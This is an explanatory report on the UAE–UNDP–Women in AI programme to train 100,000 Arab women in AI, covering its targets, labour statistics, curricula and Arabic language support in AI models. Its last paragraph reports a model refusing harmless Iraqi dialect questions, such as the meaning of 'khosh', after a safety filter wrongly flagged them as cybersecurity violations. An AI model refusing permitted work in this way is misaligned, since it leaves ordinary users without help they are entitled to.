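# The "100,000 Arab Women in AI" initiative of the UAE, UNDP and Women in AI

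## What was announced, and who is behind it?

The "100,000 Arab Women in AI" initiative is a three-year programme to give 100,000 women in 20 Arab countries skills in artificial intelligence (AI). Three organisations announced it in Dubai in November 2026: the Artificial Intelligence Office of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Women in AI, an international non-profit network. The programme has three tracks. The first trains women in AI, the second supports women-founded companies, and the third deals with government policy and with data on women's place in the field. By early December 2026 no results had appeared, and there was no public sign that teaching had begun.

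### The launch in Dubai

The announcement came during a forum whose Arabic name translates as the Arab Forum for Women in Artificial Intelligence. The Dubai Future Foundation, a Dubai government body that promotes new technology, hosted the forum during its Dubai Future Week. The fullest press account, Al Bayan's *Initiative to Empower 100,000 Arab Women in 20 Countries in 3 Years* (2026), was published in Arabic on the evening of Friday 20 November and does not include the day of the event.

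On 1 September, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai and chair of the foundation's board, ordered that Dubai Future Week be held from 18 to 21 November, as the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported in *Hamdan bin Mohammed* (2026). The newspaper's later notice, *Under the Patronage of Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai Future Week Starts on Wednesday* (2026), confirmed the 18th as the opening day. The forum therefore took place on the 18th, 19th or 20th. No official English name for the forum had surfaced by early December, and the name used above is a literal translation.

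Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI and head of the AI Office, gave two reasons for the initiative. His economic argument was that Arab women can turn knowledge and technology into lasting opportunities, so building their abilities is an investment in the region's future. He also argued that the people who build AI shape how it develops, and that a wider range of developers brings a wider range of ideas. He said the programme would prepare a new generation of Arab leaders and specialists who can take part in making AI.

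These arguments support different kinds of training. An accountant who learns to use a chatbot well may earn more, which satisfies the economic argument, but she still doesn't help design it. To influence design, women would need jobs in engineering, research and management. At the same forum, Maryam Al Mansoori, who heads capacity building at the AI Office, described the more immediate goal of giving people practical skills they can use in their own occupations. The curriculum will determine which of these two goals most of the 100,000 places serve, but nobody has published it yet.

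Zeina Ali Ahmad, UNDP's deputy regional director for the Arab States, argued that AI is changing Arab economies quickly, and that women need to help steer that change if its benefits are to reach every group in society. Al Bayan's report of the speeches includes no statistics, but UNDP gives some in a short outline of the programme on its web page *Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence Portfolio*. The outline puts the female labour force participation rate in the Arab States (the share of working-age women who have a job or are looking for one) at 18.4%, which UNDP says is the lowest in the world.

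The forum also included two panel discussions. Al Mansoori sat on the first with a public policy officer from Meta and Fadi Salem, who directs policy research at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. The second featured women who run AI businesses and organisations. Investors and technology companies also attended, but neither Al Bayan nor UNDP names a company as a partner in the initiative.

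### The partners and their records

The AI Office is part of the UAE's federal government. It developed around Al Olama's ministerial post, which the government created in 2017 and later expanded to include the digital economy and remote work. Al Olama, who launched the initiative, is also deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, according to the Dubai government's protocol site. The foundation is the forum's host.

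The office has offered AI courses for several years. In August 2026 it opened registration for the seventh cohort of a programme with the University of Birmingham, as Aletihad reported in *Registration opens for seventh cohort of UAE Artificial Intelligence Programme* (2026). That cohort runs from September 2026 to January 2027. It focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

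The office has also worked across borders, though one documented case was far smaller than the new target. In October 2025, it and Microsoft backed a fellowship in Abu Dhabi for 23 participants from eight Arab countries, according to the organiser's account in Arab Youth Centre's *Arab Youth Tech Fellowship highlights AI capacity building among Arab youth* (2025). The fellowship was part of "One Million Arab Coders in AI", a far more ambitious scheme led by the minister's office.

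In January 2024 the UAE's National Program for Coders announced AI-Forward, a course for 100 Emirati women in practical skills such as labelling data, according to Dark Reading's *AI Learning Initiative Launches for UAE Women* (2024). The 2026 target is a thousand times larger and covers 19 more countries.

UNDP is the United Nations' main development agency and works in about 170 countries and territories. Its Regional Bureau for Arab States handles the initiative alongside projects on internet access, regulation and public digital services. The bureau explains in *Digital and AI Inclusion for the Arab States* that women are one of the groups it prioritizes in this work.

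The bureau's Future Skills Academy is a better comparison for reach than the Emirati courses. UNDP runs it with the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation, a Dubai institution, and it teaches people across the Arab States. UNDP reports in *Habiba challenges stereotypes in tech* that about 13,400 female learners have enrolled since 2025, and that more than 7,100 benefited from programmes related to information and communication technology. The new initiative would have to train about 33,000 women a year, roughly two and a half times the academy's total female enrolment since 2025. The academy's figure also counts enrolments rather than completed courses.

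Women in AI is the only one of the three partners dedicated to women in this field. The network began in Paris in 2016 and, according to UNDP, is present in more than 100 countries. Its regional director, Yasmin Al Enezi, attended the forum, and its ambassador in the UAE, Latifa Al Shehhi, spoke on the second panel. Such a network can offer mentors, role models and local contacts that a ministry or a UN bureau would struggle to assemble alone. Organising courses for tens of thousands of people is a different task, and neither UNDP's outline nor Al Bayan's report includes the number of women the network has already trained in Arab countries.

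### Which 20 countries

The organisers refer to 20 Arab countries without listing them. The number matches the 20 covered by UNDP's Arab bureau, which are Algeria, Bahrain, Djibouti, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Oman, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Somalia, Sudan, Syria, Tunisia, the UAE and Yemen.

Mauritania and the Comoros are the only two of the Arab League's 22 members outside the bureau's territory. They are probably absent because UNDP manages its work in both through its Africa bureau, though the organisers have not given a reason. Both are among the League's poorer members, so the boundary does not reflect need. An online course could admit women from both countries at little extra cost, but the announcement does not provide for this.

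Conditions for running a course vary greatly across the 20 remaining countries. Qatar and the UAE are among the richest states in the world, while Somalia, Sudan and Yemen have had years of war. The programme could therefore reach many women in a few well-connected countries and hardly any elsewhere, and a single regional total would not show this.

### What the target amounts to

UNDP assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 women to the training track, where they are to follow a three-tier course designed first in Arabic. The start-up track has places for the other 1,000 women and about 200 ventures. It offers mentors, small grants and an accelerator, a fixed-term programme that prepares young companies for investors. The policy and data track has no target number of participants. It is to produce annual data reports and model policies, and hold discussions with national governments.

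Simple division gives a sense of the pace, rounded here to whole numbers:

| | Whole programme | Per year | Per average country, over three years | Per average country, per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Women in training | 99,000 | 33,000 | 4,950 | 1,650 |
| Women in the start-up track | 1,000 | 333 | 50 | 17 |
| Ventures | about 200 | 67 | 10 | 3 |
| All women | 100,000 | 33,333 | 5,000 | 1,667 |

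The 100,000 target depends almost entirely on training. The organisers could report 99% of it even if the start-up track reached nobody, and reaching twice as many women as planned through that track would add only one percentage point. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether the initiative helps women found companies, and it does not measure the policy track.

The organisers have not said whether they will divide the places equally among countries, divide them by population, or give them to whoever applies. An equal division would give each country 5,000 places. A division by population would give about 24,000 to Egypt, which has nearly a quarter of the region's roughly 490 million people, and a little over 300 to Bahrain.

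The training and start-up places in UNDP's figures add up to exactly 100,000, which suggests that UNDP counts the women in the two tracks separately. But UNDP also describes the tracks as integrated, and Al Bayan reported that they are meant to help women move from learning into business. UNDP has not explained how it would avoid counting a woman twice if she finishes the course and then enters the accelerator.

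The start-up figures also work out at five women for each venture, while young companies more often have one to three founders. UNDP may be counting employees, or it may expect many women to join the accelerator with an idea but no company. An employee of a working firm would need different support from a woman with an untested idea.

### Who leads the initiative?

The press and UNDP describe the initiative differently. According to news reports of 20 November, the AI Office launched it "in partnership with" UNDP and Women in AI. That wording appears in Al Bayan, Emarat Al Youm's *AI Office Launches Initiative to Empower 100,000 Arab Women* (2026), the Bahraini paper Gulf Daily News' *New initiative to empower 100,000 Arab women in AI* (2026) and an article with the same headline on the business site TradeArabia (2026).

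The four outlets that agree probably drew on one official text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent reports would be. Emarat Al Youm credited its article to WAM, the UAE's state news agency, which would naturally put its own government's office first. Al Bayan's opening paragraphs match that article word for word. Gulf Daily News and TradeArabia use the same opening sentence and photograph.

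UNDP, by contrast, describes a programme "led by UNDP Regional Bureau for Arab States", with Women in AI as the partner. The AI Office does not appear in that description or in UNDP's list of partners for its digital work in the region, which includes Qatar's communications ministry, the Qatari telecoms company Ooredoo and one Emirati company, Abu Dhabi Ports Group.

UNDP most likely wrote its outline first. On the same page, it refers to a meeting in Doha on 1 and 2 September 2026 as still to come. It also cites a regional total for venture capital in 2025, so at least that part of the text was written in 2026. If the outline of the women's programme dates from the same months, UNDP and Women in AI had settled the target, the three tracks and the division of places before Sheikh Hamdan ordered the Dubai event where the programme was launched, and at least eleven weeks before the launch itself.

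This dating is not certain. Organisations often update web pages piece by piece, so the paragraph about women may not date from the same time as the old sentence about a meeting in Doha. One clue to the paragraph's own age is that the latest date in it is July 2025, in a comparison of start-up funding. An outline written after the launch would probably have mentioned the AI Office.

UNDP and Women in AI probably designed the programme, and the AI Office either joined later or was still negotiating when UNDP wrote its text. Nobody disputes that the office is now a partner. Ali Ahmad named it as one at the forum, where he said UNDP was working "through the initiative" in cooperation with the AI Office and Women in AI. His remark is consistent with either account of who is in charge.

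The division into 99,000 and 1,000 women, the 200 ventures and the small grants all come from UNDP's earlier outline. Al Bayan repeated only the total, the number of countries, the duration and a general description of the tracks. The plan may have changed when a new partner joined. The descriptions already differ in emphasis, with Gulf Daily News writing of "advanced" skills and Al Bayan of specialised ones, while UNDP promised simply AI skills. Until the three partners publish a joint plan, UNDP's figures are best read as the design from before the launch.

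### What remains unpublished

As of early December 2026, no application page, entry requirements or start date for the first learners had been found. The curriculum and the names of the teachers or companies who would deliver it were also missing. No UNDP press release on the launch or statement from Women in AI had been found either, so UNDP's outline and the news reports are the main public record.

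UNDP also gives no budget for the women's programme, though it publishes figures for two other projects on the same page. A regional project on digital policy, skills and internet access has $37 million for 2025 to 2028, and a project to help digital companies expand across borders has an indicative budget of about $8 million. For the women's programme, each million dollars would come to $10 per woman, before any money went to start-up grants or policy work.

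The forum's agenda included a presentation of the partners' commitments and the next steps, so some answers may already be in writing. Al Bayan mentioned the presentation but did not report what any partner had promised.

The organisers have also not said what a woman must do to count towards the 100,000. She might need to register for a course, finish it or pass a test at the end, and in a large online programme these conditions can produce very different totals. Al Bayan gives the timeframe as "the next three years", so the deadline is about November 2029. Without a definition, people using the same records could then disagree about whether the initiative had met its target.

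## How far behind are women in AI work in the Arab States?

UNDP justifies the initiative with three figures: 18.4% of Arab women have a job or are looking for one, and women hold 22% of AI roles worldwide and under 14% of senior AI executive roles. The first figure is sound, and newer data barely change it. The two AI figures come from a 2024 study of online profiles worldwide, so they are weak evidence about Arab women. The few Arab figures available cover Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where women's share of AI jobs is close to the world average. The larger gap is in work of any kind, because so few Arab women have a job or are looking for one.

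### Women's participation in the labour force

The 18.4% figure matches the regional average in the *Gender Inequality Index* table of UNDP's Human Development Report 2025. It is for 2023 and covers all women aged 15 and over, including students and pensioners. The rate for men in the same countries is 69.8%. The Arab States do rank last among the six developing regions in the table. South Asia has the second-lowest rate, at 33.5%, and the world average is 48.5%.

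Other estimates are very close. *Female Labor Force Participation in the Middle East and North Africa* (Koettl, Gomez Tamayo and colleagues, May 2026) puts the rate at 19% in 2023. UNDP's *Regional programme document for the Arab States (2026–2029)* (2025) rounds it to 20%. These small differences don't show a trend, because the sources cover different years and sets of countries. "Middle East and North Africa" usually includes Iran, for example, which is not an Arab country and has a very low rate.

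The rates behind the average range very widely. The table below combines UNDP's rates for 2023 with 2025 estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. The World Bank released the ILO estimates in April 2026, and the map website Mappr republished them in *Mapped*.

| Country | Women, 2023 (UNDP) | Men, 2023 (UNDP) | Women, 2025 (ILO estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
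| UAE | 54.5% | 90.8% | 53.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 34.6% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Egypt | 15.0% | 69.2% | 18.5% |
| Jordan | 13.8% | 60.5% | 16.0% |
| Iraq | 10.7% | 67.2% | 10.9% |
| Yemen | 5.9% | 65.7% | 4.7% |

A woman in the UAE is about eleven times as likely to be in the labour force as a woman in Yemen. The two columns for women come from different data releases, so the difference between them does not measure change over time. For example, Egypt's rate seems to rise by 3.5 percentage points, but according to Mappr it has fallen slightly over the past decade.

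In UNDP's table, ten of the 20 countries have rates below 20%, while all six Gulf monarchies are above 34%. The simple average of the 20 national rates is about 27%, but the regional figure is much lower because the most populous countries, above all Egypt, have low rates.

The UAE helps to lead the programme, and its AI Office has run most of its courses in the country, where more than half of women are in the labour force. A course that suits them may not suit women in Iraq or Yemen. The Gulf rates also combine citizens and migrant workers, and ESCWA's *Conflict and its shockwaves* (2026), a policy brief from the UN's economic commission for Western Asia, points to large differences between the two groups. Some of the women counted in the UAE's high rate are foreign domestic workers and carers.

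Participation can also change quickly. Saudi Arabia's rate rose from 17.6% in 2010 to 33.6% in 2025, according to Mappr. It credits government reforms, including employment quotas and the right to drive. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that women in a country will stay out of work, although few governments have as much money to spend on change as Saudi Arabia had.

The participation rate also overstates how many women have jobs, since it counts those looking for work. In Lebanon, ESCWA puts women's participation at 29.4% and their unemployment rate at 32.7%, so about 20% of women of working age have a job. The same calculation gives less than 14% for Palestine.

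All these figures describe the region before the war that began on 28 February 2026 or rely on earlier data. ESCWA considers it too early to measure the war's effect on women's employment. It expects the greatest risk in Jordan, Lebanon and Palestine, where many women may stop looking for work and so no longer be counted as unemployed.

Women's jobs in the region are also concentrated in a few fields. UN Women (2026) found that education, health and public administration employ about half of all working women in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine and Syria. Governments pay for much of this work, so budget cuts would hit women hard. The concentration also suggests that the initiative's employed learners are more likely to be teachers, nurses or civil servants than programmers.

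### Where the 22% and 14% figures come from

UNDP does not name a source for its two AI figures, but both match those in *AI's Missing Link* (2024), a study by Interface, a European think tank on technology policy. Interface used data from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles and job advertisements. It classified nearly 1.6 million of the 659 million people in that database as "AI talent".

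A person could qualify through a present or past job title, such as one containing "machine learning", or through one of 11 technical skills. About 63% qualified through skills alone, and many of them may work outside AI, so UNDP's phrase "AI roles" is inaccurate. A physics teacher who lists machine learning among her skills would count the same as a full-time AI engineer.

Revelio Labs estimated the gender of people in the database from their first names, and Interface warns that this method makes mistakes. It is probably least accurate for names that were rare in the records used to build it, which may include many Arabic names. The database also covers some countries far better than others, with 94% of the labour force in the United States but only 25% in Germany.

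Interface puts women's share of senior executives at "less than 14%" in its summary but "less than 15%" in its findings and conclusion. UNDP uses the lower figure. Either way, women's share falls sharply with rank, from about 29% of entry-level AI workers.

Newer data show a higher overall share. LinkedIn examined its members in 75 economies for the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025). Women's share of members who listed AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025. The gender gap narrowed in 74 of the 75 economies over the last five of those years.

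The true share may be higher still, because women seem less likely than men to list their skills. When LinkedIn added skills inferred from the rest of each profile, women's share rose from 29.8% to 37.7%. This change in counting method alone added about eight percentage points, more than the whole increase since 2018.

The World Economic Forum's *Assessing Gender Gaps in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also reported a share of 22%, based on LinkedIn data. Interface arrived at the same number six years later from a different database. LinkedIn's own series, which uses one definition throughout, shows steady growth over that period, so the matching figures don't mean that the share stayed the same.

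UNDP's 22% fairly summarizes one study from 2024, but "just under 30%" would better describe women's share by 2025. No newer figure for senior AI executives has surfaced. The closest is from LinkedIn, which found that women held 12.2% of top executive posts in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2024. STEM is a much wider field than AI, but the figure supports UNDP's point that few women reach the top.

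### The share of AI jobs held by Arab women

The National's *The world needs more women in AI* (2025) gives a much lower figure for the region, putting women at 8% of AI professionals in the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 22% worldwide. The newspaper credits both numbers to the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report* of 2021. The 22% also appears in the Forum's 2018 chapter on AI, but the text of that chapter has no figure for the Middle East. It is unclear how the 8% was measured.

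Other evidence makes 8% hard to believe. According to LinkedIn figures reported by the trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels, women made up 27% of people in AI roles in both Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2022. The shares in 2016 were already 24% and 25%.

If the 27% figures are right and Saudi Arabia and the UAE together have 30% of the region's AI professionals, women in those two countries alone would make up 8.1% of all AI professionals in the region. The regional total could then be about 8% only if the other countries had no women in AI. A combined share of 30% is plausible because the two countries are the Arab world's main centres of AI investment. The 8% figure should not be used as a baseline unless its calculation can be shown.

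Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, from its institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a more recent and still higher figure for Saudi Arabia, where women are 32.3% of AI researchers and developers. The shares for Australia and Canada are 30.1% and 29.6%, and no country comes close to equality. Fast Company Middle East's *Women in the Middle East show strong AI uptake* describes the people in this count as AI "inventors and authors". This group is narrower than everyone who works with AI, and it probably over-represents people in universities and research laboratories.

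In these two Gulf states, women's share of AI work is about the same as the world average or slightly higher. This finding can't be generalized to the other 18 countries. No comparable figures for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan or Yemen had been found by early December 2026, and LinkedIn data would be less reliable where fewer professionals use the site.

Women's share of AI jobs also leaves out women who have no job. In a country where few women work, the share can still be fairly high if those who do are unusually well educated, even when most female graduates have no job.

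### Educated women without jobs

The World Bank's *Women and Jobs* reports that women enrol in education and graduate at rates similar to or higher than men's in most countries of a region that also includes Afghanistan and Pakistan. Yet only about one in five women there is in the labour force.

UNDP's table shows the same contrast within single countries. In five of the 20 Arab States, more women than men aged 25 and over have at least some secondary education. Women's participation is far lower than men's in all five:

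| Country | Some secondary education, women | Some secondary education, men | In the labour force, women | In the labour force, men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qatar | 86.7% | 70.2% | 61.7% | 95.3% |
| Bahrain | 88.6% | 79.9% | 41.5% | 85.1% |
| Kuwait | 62.7% | 57.8% | 47.3% | 85.9% |
| Libya | 62.2% | 45.3% | 33.2% | 60.3% |
| Palestine | 70.6% | 68.3% | 18.6% | 70.7% |

Arab women also study technical subjects in large numbers. The *UNESCO Science Report* (2021), from the UN's agency for education and science, put women at 48.5% of engineering graduates in Algeria, 44.2% in Tunisia, 43.9% in Syria, 43.2% in Oman and 42.2% in Morocco. The world average was 28%. Several Arab countries are well ahead of Western Europe and North America by this measure.

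Figures for technology jobs in those five countries are much harder to find, so a comparison is possible only for Saudi Arabia. Women made up 36.8% of STEM graduates in 2018, according to a World Bank country table that appears to be Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, they held 27% of Saudi AI roles, according to LinkedIn. The comparison is rough because AI is only one part of STEM and the two sources count different people.

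This kind of drop also occurs outside the Arab States. In LinkedIn's worldwide data, women were 35.5% of STEM graduates in 2017 but only 29.6% of those who started STEM jobs the following year. The Arab States differ because so many women there do no paid work at all. Koettl and colleagues name social norms, care duties, restrictive laws and mismatched skills among the reasons.

According to UN Women's *UN report urges immediate regional action to close critical gender gaps* (2025), 23% of employed women in the region have STEM jobs. The figure is a share of employed women, not the share of STEM jobs held by women. Because only 18.4% of women participate in the labour force, those with STEM jobs make up at most about 4% of working-age women.

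Some trained women also leave. Interface found that Egypt supplied 3.29% of the foreign AI talent in the European Union and was among the ten largest sources of foreign women in the field there. These women are not counted in Egypt's own workforce.

Haifa Al Kaylani, who founded the Arab Women's International Forum, told The National that "the gap is between graduation and employment". The evidence largely supports her. This is a difficulty for an initiative that plans to use 99% of its places for training, because many of the women it hopes to reach may already have a degree, and some may have a technical one. Another certificate will help them only if a lack of AI skills is keeping employers from hiring them.

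### Who uses generative AI

Most of the initiative's learners will probably use AI tools rather than build them, so the gap in everyday use matters as well. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt, Cranney and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people worldwide and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. The gap remained even where women and men had the same chance to try the technology, so access alone could not explain it.

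Later evidence is mixed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) again used first names to estimate how many users were women, this time for the most widely used AI product. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically female names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by the middle of 2025.

Women may still use AI less often than men, or less at work. *Close AI Gender Gap*, by the American women's leadership organisation Take The Lead, quotes a CNBC survey without giving its date. In that survey, 25% of women used AI several times a day, compared with 32% of men, and 41% of women felt that using AI at work was cheating, compared with 34% of men. LinkedIn's surveys in 12 economies found that men reported more use at work in both 2023 and 2024, while use grew among both sexes.

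Women may have caught up in trying AI but still rely on it less in their jobs, which would reconcile these results. If so, training for particular occupations would be more useful than a general introduction to chatbots, which many women no longer need. Employers may be adding to the gap. The World Economic Forum cites research by the recruitment company Randstad suggesting that firms in nearly every country surveyed prioritised men for AI training. A public programme could help to offset this, and could also reach women who have no employer.

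Searches up to early December 2026 found no survey comparing women's and men's use of generative AI across the Arab States. Internet use is a rough guide to the gap. UNDP's regional programme document reports that 64% of women and 75% of men use the internet. If women and men who are online were equally likely to use AI, Arab women overall would still be about 15% less likely to use it than Arab men. The gap in individual countries, such as Egypt or Yemen, could be much larger or smaller.

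Without a survey giving a starting figure for each country, the organisers will not be able to tell whether women's use of AI rose because of the programme or would have risen anyway. AI use can change quickly without any training scheme, as ChatGPT's user numbers show.

### How large is 100,000?

The 20 countries have about 150 million women of working age whom the programme could serve, based on UNDP's population figures. According to UNDP's regional document, about 110 million people are aged 15 to 29, and 60% of the population is under 30. In a region of roughly 490 million, that leaves about 306 million people aged 15 or older, and the estimate assumes half of them are women.

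The target would reach about 0.07% of them, or one woman in 1,500. That is about one in 280 of the roughly 28 million women in the labour force. If every place went to a woman under 30, the programme would reach just under 0.2% of that age group.

The initiative is too small to noticeably change the participation rate that UNDP cites. If all 100,000 women were outside the labour force when they enrolled, and every one then found a job, the regional rate would rise from 18.4% to just under 18.5%. Raising it by one percentage point would take about 1.5 million women.

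The same target is very large compared with the number of women in the AI profession. Interface counts about 350,000 women among 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide, so 100,000 more would increase their number by over a quarter. Few of the trainees are likely to reach that level, since a short course is not enough to train an AI engineer. But if one in ten did, the Arab States would gain 10,000 women specialists, equal to about 3% of the women in Interface's count.

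## What will the women be taught, and can they reach it?

Nobody has published a curriculum for the training track, and the only public description of how it will work is UNDP's promise of a "three-tier, Arabic-first learning pathway" for 99,000 women. Language should not be a serious obstacle. The leading AI models understand Arabic well, including its dialects, and one free introductory course in Arabic recently enrolled about twice as many women in two months as the initiative plans to train in a year. Internet access is a harder problem. More than a third of women in the region are offline, and the organisers could fill every place without enrolling any of them.

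### What the three tiers could be

UNDP does not name the tiers or say how many hours they take, who will teach them or whether they lead to a certificate. Searches in English and Arabic up to early December 2026 did not find these details elsewhere. Al Bayan's launch report adds only that the track will build technical and practical abilities.

It is also unclear whether every woman is meant to complete all three tiers. If most stop after the first, the initiative could still count 99,000 women as trained, though most would have received only an introduction. Taking every woman through all three tiers would cost far more and result in the same count.

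UNESCO's work on AI in schools shows what three tiers could mean, although nothing links it to this initiative. Miao and Shiohira's *AI Competency Framework for Students* sets out 12 competencies at three levels, called understand, apply and create. The competencies cover a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and the design of AI systems.

A clerk in a health clinic could move through similar levels. She would first learn that a chatbot can give a false answer in confident language. Next she would use one to draft letters to patients, checking each letter against the clinic's records. Finally she would build a tool that answers patients' questions from the clinic's documents.

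The top level doesn't have to be technical. UNESCO's separate framework for teachers has three levels, acquire, deepen and create, and the University of Southampton's *Where do I start?* gives an ethics example for each. A teacher first learns the main ethical issues, then uses AI safely, and finally writes ethical rules with students or colleagues. None of this requires programming, so the promise of a third tier does not mean that anyone will train as an engineer.

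Lebanon has already adapted this kind of scheme for its schools. A framework from its educational research centre, CRDP (2025), describes what students should be able to do at the "understand" and "apply" levels. The organisers could borrow from it, but working adults would need different examples.

### Three meanings of "AI skills"

"AI skills" can mean using AI tools well in an ordinary job, building products with existing models, or developing the models themselves. These take very different amounts of study. The times below are rough estimates for part-time learners.

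| | Example | What a learner needs first | Time to reach a useful level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools | A civil servant summarises reports with a chatbot and checks the result | Literacy, basic digital skills and knowledge of her job | 5 to 30 hours |
| Building products | A founder makes an app that answers farmers' questions from official guidance | Knowledge of the users and their problem; some programming helps | 3 to 6 months |
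| Developing models | An engineer trains a speech recogniser for Yemeni Arabic | Programming, probability and linear algebra | Several years for a beginner |

Existing courses suggest what the most basic training might look like. The shortest track at UN Women's AI School in Asia and the Pacific has five one-hour sessions, covering the basics of AI, responsible use, writing instructions for chatbots ("prompting") and setting up a custom chatbot.

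The school also has a three-month track with weekly classes and a project. CW Pakistan reported that the 2025 edition called for at least two hours a week from June to August. That comes to about 26 hours, not counting reading or assignments. Students on this track learn to connect a chatbot to documents they trust, so people who can't program can now do the simplest kind of product building.

UNDP's record in the region is closer to the short track. According to UNDP's *Promising results of the future skills academy one month after launch*, the earlier FutureSkills4All programme provided 114,000 hours of learning to 10,000 people. That is about 11 hours each, enough to learn to use a chatbot sensibly but too little for most people to learn to build a product.

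Technical training takes longer and reaches fewer people. Khan reported in *Emirati, Arab women sharpen AI skills* that 70 Emirati and Arab women graduated from a 20-week course in AI and machine learning run by the training company ZAKA. Teaching 99,000 women would take more than 1,400 groups of that size. Teaching even a tenth of them would take about 140, and each group would need teachers who know the subject well.

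Most of the places will therefore almost certainly go to women learning to use AI tools. To bring more Arab women into building AI, as Al Olama hopes, the organisers would have to reserve a share of the places for longer technical courses and choose women with the background to finish them.

### What is worth teaching now that AI agents write software?

AI agents now finish many software tasks by themselves, including some that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. This has made skill at producing routine work less valuable. People still have to decide what to ask for and judge whether the result is right, which usually requires knowing a particular job well.

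Courses in prompting age quickly. UN Women's curriculum teaches learners to give a model worked examples and ask it to reason step by step. These techniques made a large difference to early chatbots, but current models often reason through a problem without being told to. Learners will still need to describe a task clearly, supply the right documents and test the answer. A course can teach these habits through real work, without making learners memorise prompt formulas.

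Beginner coding has a similar problem. A woman who has learned only to write short programs can do little that an agent can't do faster. But to build a product, she must know enough to notice when an agent has skipped a test or exposed customers' data. Her course could let an agent write code from the first week and focus on teaching her to define the problem, test the code and keep it secure. Women who want to develop models still need to learn programming and mathematics properly.

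Data labelling is the clearest example of a skill that has changed within a few years. The eight-week AI-Forward course, announced in 2024, prepared Emirati women to label data for Arabic AI, according to the Meem Foundation's *Ureed AI-Forward Flagship Program*. AI models can now do much of the simpler work, such as sorting texts by topic.

Researchers still pay people for harder judgements about language. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) employed 26 native speakers to revise and translate test conversations for 13 Arab countries, and banned them from using AI to do it. But the whole dataset cost about $10,000, or less than $400 per person. This work is a poor basis for training tens of thousands of women, because each project needs few people and a short course can't provide the thorough knowledge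 of a dialect that it requires.

Checking AI's work in a familiar field is more promising. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 models on Iraqi language and public life. In one task, the models had to extract six details from simulated official letters, including the date, the reference number and the action required. The best model got only 56.4% of the details right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested three days after its release, got 53.7%.

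Some models copied the whole letterhead when the answer was the name of one office. Others reworded the required action or invented details. The test exaggerates the weakness somewhat, because the strict marking could count a partly correct answer as wrong and there is no human score for comparison. Even so, an experienced clerk would probably spot an invented reference number at once, while someone who knew only about AI might not.

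This is encouraging for the initiative because many of its employed learners are likely to be teachers, nurses or civil servants, who already have the knowledge that the models lack. In a course, they could bring documents from their own work, with private details removed, and practise finding errors in a model's output. This would also suit the goal Al Mansoori described at the launch, of helping people use AI in their own occupations.

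The organisers will have to revise the material often, because a course written in early 2027 may be badly out of date by the initiative's last year. One partner, the AI Office, has shown it can keep up, since its current course with the University of Birmingham already covers AI agents.

### Standard Arabic and the dialects

Arabic speakers learn to read and write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of schools, government and news. At home and at work they speak dialects that vary from country to country. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,135 exam questions translated by hand into five of these dialects. In one question, the word for "women" is *nisa* in standard Arabic, *sittat* in Egyptian, *harim* in Saudi, *niswan* in Syrian and *ayalat* in Moroccan.

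Some dialects are also closer to standard Arabic than others. Of all the distinct words in the standard and Saudi versions of the questions, 70% appeared in both. For the standard and Moroccan versions, the figure was 41%.

Written lessons in standard Arabic could therefore serve most of the region, but live classes would work better with local teachers. Standard Arabic will not suit everyone. Most people in Somalia speak Somali at home, and many in Iraq speak Kurdish. Women who are less comfortable with standard Arabic, often because they left school early, would find spoken lessons in their own dialect easier.

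A course in English would exclude many more women. Zawya's *ELEVATE expands worldwide as ICAIRE aims to empower 25,000 women in AI* describes a programme by a Saudi-based centre and Microsoft that teaches machine learning to women around the world, entirely in English. The 2025 edition of UN Women's AI School was also taught in English. UNDP's Arabic-first plan has an advantage over both for women in the Arab States, although it leaves room for English in the higher tiers. Some English would be hard to avoid there, because programming languages and most technical documentation use it.

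### How well AI models handle Arabic

The leading AI models now work well in Arabic, which matters because a course in Arabic would be of limited use if the tools worked well only in English. Al Kautsar and colleagues gave models conversations from 13 countries and asked them to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. GPT-5 chose correctly 94.3% of the time in standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well in both, and newer models have since replaced these two.

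*Mizan* appears to contradict this finding, but for the strongest models, nearly all of the gap it reports comes from reading official letters. Nine models scored 100% in standard Arabic but none scored above 85% on the Iraqi questions, and Alseelawi and Aljumaily describe the difference as a dialect gap. The Iraqi score is the average of three parts: understanding the dialect, knowledge of Iraq, and reading official letters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 84.4% on the Iraqi questions and scored 53.7% on the letters, so it averaged more than 99% on the other two parts.

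Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused seven Iraqi questions, including one about the meaning of the everyday word *khosh* ("good"), because its safety system classified them as cybersecurity violations. None of the other 26 models refused any questions. Developers can fix an error like this, but a beginner who encountered it might conclude that AI was not made for people who speak like her.

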